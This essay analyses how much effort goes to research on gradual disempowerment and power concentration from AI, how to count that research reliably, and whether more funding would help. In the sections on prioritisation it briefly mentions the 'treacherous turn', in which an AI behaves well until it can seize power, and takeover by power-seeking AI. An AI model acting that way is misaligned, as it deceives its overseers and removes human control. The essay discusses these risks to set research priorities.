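Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and used keywords, then a language model, to narrow them down to 6,442. They classed each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by its keywords, and each author by their papers. They drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

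In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. About 47% were between safety researchers, 36% were between ethics researchers, and the other 17% were between the two groups. The same-group share was lower among collaborations involving a safety researcher (73.5%) and among those involving an ethics researcher (68.2%), because each cross-group collaboration counts in both of these calculations but only once in the overall one.

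These numbers are consistent only if the calculation uses two groups. But 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either left them out of this calculation or put them in one of the two groups. The method also creates some of the separation. It groups authors by their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they are likely to end up in the same group.

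The evidence that the two fields depend on a few people to connect them is weaker. Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers in their abstract, but their detailed results are about authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and 88.1% of these chains passed through the 5% of authors with the most links. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which is common in science.

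Safety and ethics researchers were modestly separated in the network. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

Even if the fields had no authors in common, they would not necessarily be duplicating each other's work. They could be studying different questions, and researchers can read and cite people they have never met. For example, Kulveit and colleagues cite economists and political scientists throughout, and Restrepo cites an essay series on keeping people economically relevant after AGI. Pairs of papers that reach the same result by the same method without citing each other would be better evidence of duplication.

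The keyword lists also divide structural risk topics between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller put "job automation", "economic displacement" and "power asymmetry" on the ethics list, and "race to the bottom" and "AI arms race" on the safety list. A paper on how competition pushes companies to replace their workers could easily contain words from both lists. It would then count as mixed, as only 9.5% of the papers did.

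### Crediting neighbouring work

A relevance weight can credit part of a neighbouring field's work to a problem, just as it credited part of an organisation's grant. If R is direct spending on the problem, and each neighbouring field has spending Nᵢ and weight wᵢ, the adjusted total is

adjusted R = R + Σ wᵢ × Nᵢ

A weight of 10% means that $10 spent in the neighbouring field does as much for the problem as $1 spent on it directly.

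In the earlier example, an extra dollar did 20 times as much good on a problem that had received $20 million as on one that had received $400 million. Suppose neighbouring fields have also spent $500 million on work related to the first problem. At a weight of 10%, this work adds $50 million, so the first problem has in effect received $70 million, and an extra dollar does 5.7 times as much good there instead of 20.

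| Weight | Credit for neighbouring work | Adjusted total | Advantage over the $400m problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $20m | 20 to 1 |
| 1% | $5m | $25m | 16 to 1 |
| 10% | $50m | $70m | 5.7 to 1 |
| 50% | $250m | $270m | 1.5 to 1 |

The advantage would disappear at a weight of 76%. Doubling the neighbouring spending has the same effect as doubling its weight, so these results depend as much on the $500 million figure as on the weight. Real neighbouring budgets are also very uncertain.

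One reason to give the older fields a high weight is that they supply most of the foundations for the argument about gradual disempowerment. Without Acemoglu and Restrepo's model or the research on oil states, people working on that argument would need years to develop substitutes. The older fields also have trained people and good data, and can take up a new question quickly, as Restrepo did when he moved from ordinary automation to AGI. Results that make the argument less likely to be true deserve credit too. If research showed that total wages would stay high after AGI, people worried about structural risk could spend less effort on incomes and more on political influence.

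The argument for giving neighbouring fields a low weight is that most of their work addresses other problems. Another study of biased hiring software, for example, may be valuable without making a permanent loss of human influence any less likely. Useful results also have to reach the people who need them, and someone has to work out whether a finding about oil revenue or factory robots still holds when AI can replace nearly everyone. That work costs money, and researchers in established fields have little reason to do it.

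The label counts can help set a weight for AI ethics. If 7–19% of AI ethics papers are about work, public debate or corporate power, and each counts a quarter as much as a paper written directly on the problem, the weight is about 2–5%. The quarter is only a guess, but it is easier to argue about than a single weight for the whole field.

Separate weights also show how much of the credit comes from each field. Suppose the $500 million consists of $100 million in economics weighted at 20%, $100 million in political science at 15% and $300 million in AI ethics at 5%. The credit is $20 million, $15 million and $15 million, or $50 million in total, the same as with a uniform weight of 10%. But another $100 million would add $20 million if it went to economics and only $5 million if it went to AI ethics.

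A fair comparison would count related work for both problems. Research on making ordinary software reliable, for example, may help technical alignment. If the $400 million problem had $1 billion of related work, counted at the same 10% weight, its adjusted total would be $500 million, and the ratio would be 7.1 to 1 instead of 5.7 to 1.

The formula also treats neighbouring work as a substitute for direct work, although the two can support each other. Once economists have modelled wages after AGI and political scientists have measured how tax revenue affects accountability, one researcher can combine the results fairly cheaply. The $500 million would then raise the value of the next dollar spent on direct work, while the formula would show a decrease.

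The right weight therefore depends on the project a funder is considering. A weight of 50% could be too low for a study of how automation affects labour's share of income, because economists have already built the models and collected much of the data. For a study of whether replacing wages with state payments would weaken citizens' influence over their government, a weight near 1% might be more reasonable, and most of the original 20-to-1 advantage would remain.

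## How could the counts be made more reliable?

Relevance weights are useful only if the counts behind them are roughly right, and the published counts have errors that better methods could reduce. Classifiers wrongly include papers in rare categories. Lists of researchers leave out anyone the compilers haven't heard of, and searches miss relevant work that doesn't use the search terms.

### False positives in a rare category

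Suppose that 0.5% of the 69,290 papers in Silva and Oduro's collection, or about 346, are about structural risk. A classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly includes 2% of the rest would return about 312 papers on structural risk and 1,379 others. The apparent share would be 2.4%, nearly five times the true one, and more than four in five of the selected papers would be about something else.

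The 2% error rate distorts the count so much because it applies to almost the whole collection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in estimating how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the rules. If 0.1% of views involve such content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of detections wrong.

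Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with screening tests for uncommon diseases, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it in 1978. Let s be the true share of structural papers and p the apparent share. Let r be the fraction of structural papers that the classifier finds, and f the fraction of other papers that it wrongly admits. Then

p = r × s + f × (1 − s)

and solving for s gives

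s = (p − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the example, this is (2.44% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 0.44% ÷ 88% = 0.5%, the true share.

The weak point is the subtraction p − f, which leaves a very small number. The table shows the result if researchers misjudge f when its true value is 2%.

| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected share | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.62% | 1,121 |
| 1.5% | 1.06% | 736 |
| 1.9% | 0.61% | 425 |
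| **2.0%** | **0.50%** | **346** |
| 2.1% | 0.39% | 268 |
| 2.4% | 0.05% | 32 |
| 2.5% | below zero | – |

A mistake about r matters much less. If researchers assumed 80% instead of 90%, the corrected share would be 0.56%.

Researchers would have to check about 4,700 non-structural papers by hand to measure f to within 0.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. Even then, the corrected count could lie between about 30 and 690.

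A medical example has the same weakness. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant people in East Africa. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction lowered this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 points, larger than the estimate. The false positive rate came from a separate study that included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. Without that one false positive, the corrected figure would have been about 5.7%.

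The correction works better for more common categories. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used language models to label 2,977 British police logs, and the models labelled 12.8% as showing evidence of substance misuse. After human review, the corrected figure was 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7–6.5%. That estimate is precise enough to be useful, but substance misuse is ten times as common in these logs as structural risk is in the example.

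The formula also assumes that error rates are the same throughout the collection, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges when using it, but they may well differ between conferences. Silva and Oduro's classification agreed with Roytburg and Miller's on 97% of the papers both covered at one ethics conference, but on only 37% at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Much of that gap comes from different definitions of safety, but a hand-checked sample from ethics conferences would still be a poor guide to the rest of the collection.

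The correction also can't help if the classifier finds nothing, because the formula gives zero or less when p is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check that reported no defects in a batch of an AI agent's work, although human reviewers confirmed 23. A count has the same problem if none of its categories covers gradual disempowerment.

For a collection of this size, it would be better to read all 1,691 selected papers. That would remove the false positives, so f would no longer matter, and the only remaining error would be the roughly 35 structural papers that the classifier missed. These are hard to find, because a random sample of 2,000 unselected papers would contain about one. Dobi and colleagues, who were also measuring something rare, sampled high-scoring items more often and gave each of them less weight in the estimate. Their samples then contained 6 to 11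 times as many violations for the same amount of labelling. This method would help less with structural papers that use unfamiliar vocabulary, because the classifier might give them low scores.

### People missing from every list

Capture-recapture began as a way to count animals. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, and sees how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning works for names. Suppose one list of structural-risk researchers has 40 names, another has 30, and 15 people are on both. The first list includes half of the people on the second, so it probably includes about half of the field:

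total ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 15 = 80

The lists name 55 different people between them, which leaves about 25 whom both missed.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) derives a more exact formula, which gives about 28 people missed, with a standard deviation of 13. The total is then about 83, with a range of 70 to 96 within one standard deviation.

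A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, so that people on one are no more likely than anyone else to be on the other. Two compilers who attend the same AI safety events and read the same forums will tend to name the same well-connected people, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If both compilers knew only the same network of 80 people, the formula would give a total of 80 whether 10 or 500 political scientists worked on the problem outside that network.

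*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows how to test the effect of this assumption. If being on one list doubles a person's odds of being on the other, the number missing from both also doubles, from 25 to 50 in the example, for a total of 105. If the odds are five times as high, 125 people are missing and the total is 180.

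They applied this to civilian deaths in the Kosovo war, using four lists that documented 4,400 people. Treating two of the lists as independent put the total at 9,691. Assuming that a death on one of those two had about 1.4 times the odds of appearing on the other raised the estimate to 12,942. The overlap between the lists can't show which assumption is right, so Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against publishing any estimate unless someone can justify its assumption from what they know about the lists.

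Webster and Kemp are more lenient and think even a minimum is better than no estimate. For structural risk, a minimum could show that the field is larger than its lists suggest, but it couldn't support the claim that the field is small.

Compilers may also copy from each other. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examines a similar problem in estimates of drug use, where one service refers people directly to another. Someone on the second list only because of a referral provides no information about how many people are missing. In a simulation with a true population of 200,000, a model that ignored such referrals gave an estimate of 154,400.

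The method can do little with data as poor as the lists of organisations from 80,000 Hours and the LessWrong post. The first list has four names and the second has three, with only Forethought on both. The simple formula gives an estimate of 12 organisations, while Webster and Kemp's gives 18, with an undefined standard deviation. The lists also cover different subjects, which reduces the overlap and makes both estimates too high.

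Better lists would come from sources that have little contact with each other, such as economics journals, a grants database and the programmes of AI safety events. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three lists, because researchers need a third to check whether the other two are independent. Even three may not be enough for a reliable estimate. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* (Jones, Welton and colleagues, 2015) used three lists to estimate how many people in Bristol injected drugs, and five models fitted the data equally well, with estimates from 2,740 to 6,890. The team settled on 2,770 after removing direct referrals and long-term patients from one list, allowing for unstable housing, and checking the results against drug-related deaths.

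A survey of a few universities could provide a similar outside check. If it found ten people working on structural risk and only four were on any list, the lists would cover about 40% of the field. The estimated total would then be nearly 140 people, compared with the 55 named, but it would be very uncertain because the sample is only ten people.

### Work that uses other words

Searchers could find relevant work that uses other terms by starting from papers that clearly belong, such as *Gradual Disempowerment*, and following citations in both directions. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites earlier research on automation and oil states, and newer papers cite it in turn. Looking up papers that cite the older works finds more, but most are irrelevant, so a searcher would need to keep only those that also discuss AI or automation.

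Each round of reading also adds terms for the next search. The terms below would be a reasonable start, each combined with "AI" or a similar word where needed.

| Field | Search terms |
|---|---|
| Economics | labour share, task displacement, automation and wages |
| Political science | rentier state, resource curse, military coup |
| Law | a-legality, delegation of public authority, regulatory capture |
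| Psychology | over-reliance, deskilling |
| AI ethics | algorithmic management, corporate capture |
| AI safety | gradual disempowerment, passive loss of control, multi-agent safety |

Software can suggest more. Before labelling papers by hand, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used one program to map which terms appear together and another to group similar papers. They left out blog posts, which usually lack usable metadata. A search for the narrow count would have to include them, because much of the work it covers first appears on forums.

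Reviewers can't easily tell when to stop reading, since nobody knows how many relevant papers exist. One approach is to read a random sample first. *When to stop reviewing* gives an example in which 5 relevant papers in a sample of 100 imply about 500 in a collection of 10,000, though the estimate is imprecise. A sample of that size would be nearly useless for a category that makes up 0.5% of the collection, because about 61% of such samples would contain no relevant papers.

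*Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) suggests using capture-recapture to decide when to stop searching. If a keyword search finds 200 structural papers and a citation search finds 120, with 80 in common, the estimated total is 300. The two searches have found 240 of these, or 80%, so a team that wanted 90% would keep looking.

This can give false confidence. In a medical review that Webster and Kemp discuss, two people found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 in common, which implies that together they missed only about four. But both were reading the same set of about 8,000 records, so the estimate excludes papers that never entered the set. A count of structural risk research would likewise miss an economist's paper that uses none of the search terms and cites none of the starting papers. Estimates also depend on the choice of model. According to *Regularization approaches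 in clinical biostatistics*, two models gave estimates of 82 and 127 for the number of articles another medical review had missed.

Two coders from different fields, perhaps an economist and an AI safety researcher, should then judge the same sample separately, using a written definition. An agreement statistic such as kappa would show how often they differ, but the reasons they differ are more useful. If one coder overlooked a sentence, rereading will settle the disagreement. But the economist may see a paper on automated tax collection as a study of public finance, while the safety researcher sees a state that needs fewer officials. In that case, the definition needs another rule or example.

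Researchers can also test the classifier on the papers this search finds. If the classifier selects only 60 of 100 structural papers from other disciplines, its r for that work is closer to 60% than to 90%.

### A yearly count

These methods could be combined in a protocol like this:

1. Publish the definitions of the narrow, middle and broad counts, with examples, before counting starts.
2. Screen papers and grants with a classifier, read everything it selects, and check a weighted sample of the rest.
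3. Add work from citation and vocabulary searches in other disciplines.
4. Split each grant and job by fraction instead of assigning it to one field.
5. Report all three counts together, each with a range.
6. Publish the disputed cases, with each coder's reasons.
7. Repeat the count every year, and recount earlier years whenever the method changes.

A researcher who spends two days a week on power concentration would add 0.4 FTE to the middle count. Organisations could report these fractions themselves, which would be better than guessing from a team page. Organisations might exaggerate if funders had just become interested in the subject, so whoever does the count should check the answers against published projects.

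For grants, a count could start from Manifund's Trace, which anyone may download and reuse, although AI assigned most of its subject tags. A change of method can look like growth, as it partly did in McAleese's estimates. Recounting earlier years with the new method would prevent this. Dobi and colleagues similarly relabel old content periodically when Pinterest's policies change.

No one has published an estimate of the labour such a count would need, so the reading times in the table below are assumptions. The number of selected papers comes from the example above, and the number of organisations comes from McAleese's analysis.

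| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Papers the classifier selects | 1,691, two coders, 3 minutes each | 169 |
| Sample of the other papers | 2,000, two coders, 3 minutes each | 200 |
| Papers from other disciplines | 5,000, one coder, 3 minutes each | 250 |
| Second coder's sample of those | 500, 3 minutes each | 25 |
| New grants | 1,000, 5 minutes each | 83 |
| Staff time | 116 organisations, 2 hours each | 232 |
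| Disputed cases | 200, two coders, 15 minutes each | 100 |
| Definitions, training and publication | – | 300 |
| **Total** | | **about 1,360** |

At 1,700 working hours a year, this is 0.8 FTE, or $120,000–240,000 at the staff costs assumed earlier. If each paper took six minutes instead of three, the total would be about 1.2 FTE. Machine labelling should add little to the cost, since Dobi and colleagues put it about 95% below that of human review. Silva and Oduro cut their model costs by about 81% when they screened every paper with a short set of instructions and used a longer set only for those that passed.

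This is modest for a large funder, but 0.8 FTE equals 8–40% of the estimated staff in the narrow count. It would make little sense for people already studying gradual disempowerment to interrupt their research to do the counting. Research assistants could do most of the reading, and specialists could handle the definitions and disputed cases. A funder could also save money by repeating the full search every few years and updating only grants and staff in between.

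The choice of definition alone changed the count of the twelve earlier examples from one to nine, and even a perfect count would not settle which definition to use. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't settle it either, because it treats the human coders' labels as correct and adjusts the classifier's total to match. If two careful coders disagreed about whether 1% of the 69,290 papers belonged, about 693 papers would be in dispute, twice the number of structural papers in the example. Publishing a list of the disputed papers would at least let readers apply their own definition and recalculate the total.

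## Does a small field mean that more effort would do good?

An accurate count would show how few resources go to structural risk, but not whether another person or dollar would achieve much. A field can be small because few people have heard of the problem, or because people have looked at it and decided that it is imaginary or hopeless. In the second case, the field's size is a reason to stay away. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared only in January 2025, so unfamiliarity could explain much of the narrow count, but some informed people also have doubts about the problem.

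### The case for early work

In 2025 a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* published a list of research projects on the subject, and expected that a motivated and smart undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10–20 hours each. A hundred such projects would take 1,000–2,000 hours, or about 0.6–1.2 FTE.

Some of the projects would develop the best version of each objection to the argument, or study how power shifted in earlier periods. Others would simulate hundreds of interacting AI agents, or design indicators of how much influence people still have. The co-author most wanted to work on the indicators but was not doing so, which suggests that the field lacks time more than ideas.

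The list also includes much harder work, such as a formal theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other's values. The co-author's best guess was that people would have to wait for aligned AI to develop that theory. The work that needs few resources is therefore mostly first steps, and someone experienced still has to check what the undergraduate produces.

A small early grant can occasionally lead to something much larger. In the young field of AI welfare, a grant through Manifund paid Robert Long to research AI consciousness for five weeks instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of one of Anthropic's models. But people who promote small grants pick successes like this one, so this example doesn't show how often such grants work.

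According to 80,000 Hours, so few people have tried to prevent extreme power concentration that nobody can yet tell how tractable it is. That uncertainty can itself be a reason to spend a little. Suppose a funder has $20 million, and established work does 1 unit of good per $1 million. Work on a new problem has a 10% chance of doing 5 units per $1 million and a 90% chance of doing nothing. Spending everything on established work does 20 units of good, and spending everything on the new problem does 10 on average. If $2 million of pilot projects could reveal whether the new problem is tractable, the funder could put the other $18 million wherever it would do more good:

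(10% × 18 × 5) + (90% × 18 × 1) = 25.2 units

The pilots would be worth funding even if the chance of success were only about 3%. But this argument supports a large programme only if the pilots succeed, and it assumes that they produce clear results, which research on gradual disempowerment may not do. A pilot could show that an indicator of human influence is measurable without showing that any government would act on it.

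Some support for the claim of neglect comes from people who don't share the usual AI safety position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI itself. They reject the idea that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, but they criticise people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They favour many defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and call societal resilience the most neglected.

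They were announcing STABL, a new research organisation that will work on resilience, so they had a reason to stress the gap, and they don't give a count. Resilience is also a much wider subject than structural risk. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, for example, mostly covers other risks. The claim is therefore better evidence for giving more attention to institutions than for giving more attention to gradual disempowerment.

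### Is the problem real, and can anyone solve it?

Gradual disempowerment depends on institutions no longer needing people, and some scholars doubt that this will happen. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue against expecting a truly post-human bureaucracy, even with artificial general intelligence. If they are right, states will go on depending on officials, and one of the main steps in the argument for gradual disempowerment fails. In the institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention where mistakes would be dangerous, which would give society time to adjust.

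Slow adoption is the weaker objection, because the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is gradual. A delay of 20 years would make the work less urgent but would not change the eventual outcome of competition. Farrell and Shalizi's objection that full replacement will never happen is more serious. But even without full replacement, people could lose much of their influence if a state came to need only a tenth of the officials it has now.

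80,000 Hours lists several reasons why power might not become concentrated. AI might never become capable enough, or automating AI research might not give any developer a lasting lead. Voters, the media and today's powerful people might successfully defend their positions. People who distrust AI systems might also hesitate to use them in a coup, in case the systems turned on them. 80,000 Hours accepts that any of these could happen but still considers the risk high enough to be very concerning.

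The problem could also be real but too hard to solve. A participant in an online discussion of gradual disempowerment pointed out that, in the usual story, millions of people see the problem and still can't get society to act. A tiny group acting before most people believe in the problem might do even worse. The participant compared it to a small group in 1990 that foresaw the fake news and democratic backsliding of around 2020. It is hard to say what that group could have done with $100 million a year and a mediocre reputation.

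Someone in 1990 could perhaps have prepared by starting to collect data on trust in the news, which nobody can go back and collect now. Researchers who want to know whether people are losing influence over a government will likewise need measurements from before its officials were replaced. Such preparation costs little and can begin before society is convinced, but it would not prevent anything unless someone later used the data.

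80,000 Hours is more optimistic about power concentration, because almost everyone would lose from it, including most people who are powerful today. But it warns that work on the subject could backfire. Detailed descriptions of how to seize power might give someone ideas, and if everyone expects a power grab, some may try to seize it first. Stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. These risks are smaller for work such as transparency rules than for detailed research on threats, so the value of an extra researcher depends a good deal on the project and the person's judgement.

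### Would the problem solve itself?

Capable AI might do this work better than people can today. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and others have argued that AI agents aligned to a person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem of gradual disempowerment for them. If so, technical alignment would indirectly contribute to structural work, and much of today's structural work would soon be obsolete.

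The main reply is that an agent can serve its owner well and still make the collective problem worse. An AI adviser might correctly tell a company that it will lose customers unless it replaces its staff, and rival companies' advisers would tell them the same. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm in democracies, economies and legal systems that are not ready for it.

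Aligned AI is therefore more likely to solve the problem if it helps people make and enforce agreements. The *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author thinks many of these dangers, though not all, would be much weaker if AI delegates could bargain on everyone's behalf at almost no cost. But such delegates could protect people's interests only if people still had something to bargain with.

A similar disagreement came up in the comments on Forethought's launch post, where someone asked whether the new organisation would develop plans to avoid gradual disempowerment. A team member replied that this was in scope and that some colleagues were quite worried about it, but gave three reasons for being less convinced. People would probably foresee the bad scenarios and stop them, especially with help from advanced AI. The more likely scenarios might be "alien" without being particularly bad. And where the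 outcome would be bad, changing course seemed especially hard.

The commenter answered that many people, including many in AI safety, were not seeing the problem coming. The commenter added that seeing it would not be enough, because it results from social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, each party does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when they all make it. The table shows an invented example, with one company's profit in millions of dollars.

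| | Rival keeps its staff | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps its staff** | 10 | 4 |
| **Company automates** | 12 | 6 |

Each company earns more by automating whatever its rival does, so both automate and earn $6 million each instead of the $10 million they would earn if both kept their staff. Perfect foresight wouldn't change their choices, because each company would still lose money by being the only one to keep its staff. A $3 million tax on automating would solve the problem, because keeping staff would then earn a company $10 million rather than $9 million if its rival also kept staff, and $4 million rather than $3 million if its rival automated.

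This example partly supports both sides. The commenter is right that awareness isn't enough, but governments can and do change incentives once voters demand it. A tax is harder to keep if the rival is in a country without one, or if the companies have enough influence to block it. The argument that society will respond is therefore strongest for harms that one government can control and that become visible while voters still have power over that government.

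The Forethought team member thought that gradual disempowerment would be a reason to favour developing artificial general intelligence in a single project, perhaps run by several countries, but was very unsure about this. The *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author guessed that centralising development would reduce racing, but thought it might make a coup more likely and weaken citizens' influence over the state. The co-author also warned that competition is not the whole problem, because technology can make people act against their own interests without any competitive pressure. Ending the race alone could leave that danger in place.

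### Should technical alignment come first?

80,000 Hours ranks a takeover by power-seeking AI above every other problem, including power concentration. One argument for this order is that an alignment failure would probably come sooner, and better institutions would be little use to people who had already lost control to a misaligned system.

That argument has less effect than one might expect. In the earlier example, an extra dollar for the smaller problem did 20 times as much good as one for the larger. Suppose the smaller problem is structural risk, and there is a 20% chance that misaligned AI takes over before work on structural risk can do any good. That work then has 80% of its former expected value, so the extra dollar does 16 times as much good instead of 20. If the chance were 90%, it would do twice as much. Work on alignment would also lose some of its lasting value if there were,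 for example, a 30% chance that people would gradually lose control even after alignment succeeded.

The case for funding alignment first is stronger if structural work can wait. If others could do the same structural work equally well in 2030, a funder could pay for alignment now and switch later. Drafting a new tax could probably wait, but collecting data from before institutions change could not, nor could training the people a larger field will need.

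Another participant in the online discussion was asked how to divide effort between gradual disempowerment and a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power. The participant thought that work on the treacherous turn was still underfunded and that gradual disempowerment was much less ready to use more money. But the two may need different skills. A tax law specialist who joins a structural project doesn't take anyone away from interpretability research, so the two areas compete less for people than for money.

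### Who could use the money?

80,000 Hours includes power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but for now it advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It says the area has few jobs, and that people who lack good judgement on such sensitive questions and have nobody to give them feedback should probably do something else. In its profile of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, it says the best interventions are unclear and suggests more research. Both positions are consistent with the field being neglected, but they imply that only some people could contribute usefully.

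Longview Philanthropy treats the shortage of people as a problem that money can help fix. Its 2026 call on power concentration made field-building a priority because too few people work on the problem directly. The call's career funding typically lasts about three months. The Astralis Foundation's call on middle powers also has a strand for growing the field. Humanity AI is seeking applicants who haven't usually seen themselves as shaping AI, but mainly for work other than research.

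New people also need supervision. A Manifund grantmaker has doubted that long stipends for talented young researchers are the right use of money, even when there is plenty of it, unless the researchers also have mentors, useful feedback and access to advanced models. That comment was about AI safety in general, but a very small field has fewer mentors.

If each of the 2–10 FTEs in the narrow count could supervise two newcomers a year, they could take on 4–20 people annually. At $150,000–300,000 per person, this would cost $0.6–6 million a year. Adding more people would leave some newcomers without an experienced supervisor, and any supervision would take time from the existing researchers' own work. The limit would be much higher if economists and political scientists helped, because a professor who knows the literature on oil states can supervise a student who applies it to AI. Paying for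 part of that professor's time might achieve more than funding a student to work alone.

There is very little evidence on how many good proposals exist. The *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author offered comments to the first ten people who sent in a one-page plan, and at last count had received seven. That is a respectable response to a forum post, but it hardly suggests that many people have plans ready. OpenAI's call for economic policy ideas drew far more responses than it could fund, so plenty of people want to work on related topics, though many of those responses may have been weak.

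The new calls in 2026 don't settle the matter yet, because Longview's announcement doesn't include the number of applications and Astralis may not finish deciding until mid-December.

The most useful figure would be the number of good proposals that a funder rejected for lack of money. Suppose a call can pay for 30 projects and receives 200 proposals. If 60 are good enough, more money would fund projects that would otherwise be rejected. If only 12 are good enough, the funder has money to spare, and another capable applicant would help more than additional money. The total number of proposals is the same in both cases, so it would be of little use by itself.

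AI could eventually ease the shortage of people by doing some of the research. Most research on structural risk is open-ended, however, and Kapoor and colleagues report that AI is progressing much more slowly on open-ended tasks than on tasks with easily checked answers. They also report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that the most advanced AI agents wrote for their tests. If AI caught up on open-ended tasks, a funder could buy research without waiting for people to be trained, and the shortage would matter much less.

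### Forecasting neglect

A fast-growing field can be less neglected than its current budget suggests, because a project started today may pay off only years later, when the field is larger. Suppose a small field receives $2 million in 2026 and its funding doubles every year, while a larger field receives a steady $100 million a year. For simplicity, the table ignores spending before 2026.

| Year | Small field, that year | Small field, total so far | Larger field, total so far | Ratio of totals |
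|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2m | $2m | $100m | 50 to 1 |
| 2027 | $4m | $6m | $200m | 33 to 1 |
| 2028 | $8m | $14m | $300m | 21 to 1 |
| 2029 | $16m | $30m | $400m | 13 to 1 |
| 2030 | $32m | $62m | $500m | 8 to 1 |
| 2031 | $64m | $126m | $600m | 5 to 1 |

If both problems need to be solved by the end of 2031 and are otherwise equal, the logarithmic curve implies that an extra dollar does about five times as much good in the smaller field. An estimate based only on 2026 would overstate that advantage tenfold.

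The result depends on how fast the two fields grow relative to each other. If the larger field's funding also doubled every year, the ratio would stay at 50 to 1. Something similar may be happening in AI safety, where total giving is growing about as fast as giving for work on structural risk.

Early spending can also determine how fast a field grows. Suppose five experienced researchers each train one person a year, and each newcomer does the same from the following year. The field would have 10 people after one year and 160 after five. If training started a year later, the field would have only 80 by then. Real training usually takes longer, but the example shows why a dollar spent on supervision now may be worth more than the table implies.

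AI safety could soon have far more money available. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). At the IPO price, that 80% is worth $112 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows which causes they will choose. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, has projected that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

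0.01% of that $40 billion would provide $4 million a year for research on gradual disempowerment, more than the highest estimate of the narrow count's funding in 2025. The donors might equally give it nothing. Many of them know AI safety through their work on models, and research on power concentration may reach conclusions that their companies dislike. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the value of those companies.

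That value could fall. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. If giving fell in proportion, a 10% chance of such a crash would lower the expected $40 billion to $36.8 billion. The more serious danger is that most funders would lose money at once, because several large donors to AI safety have also invested in AI. A research group that had hired people because it was promised grants might then have to close.

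Another commenter replied that funding might also be worth much less after a crash, presumably because AI would advance more slowly. That is plausible for research that must be finished before AI reaches a certain level, since researchers would have more time. But a small field that lost its few experienced researchers would have to train their replacements before it could use the extra years.
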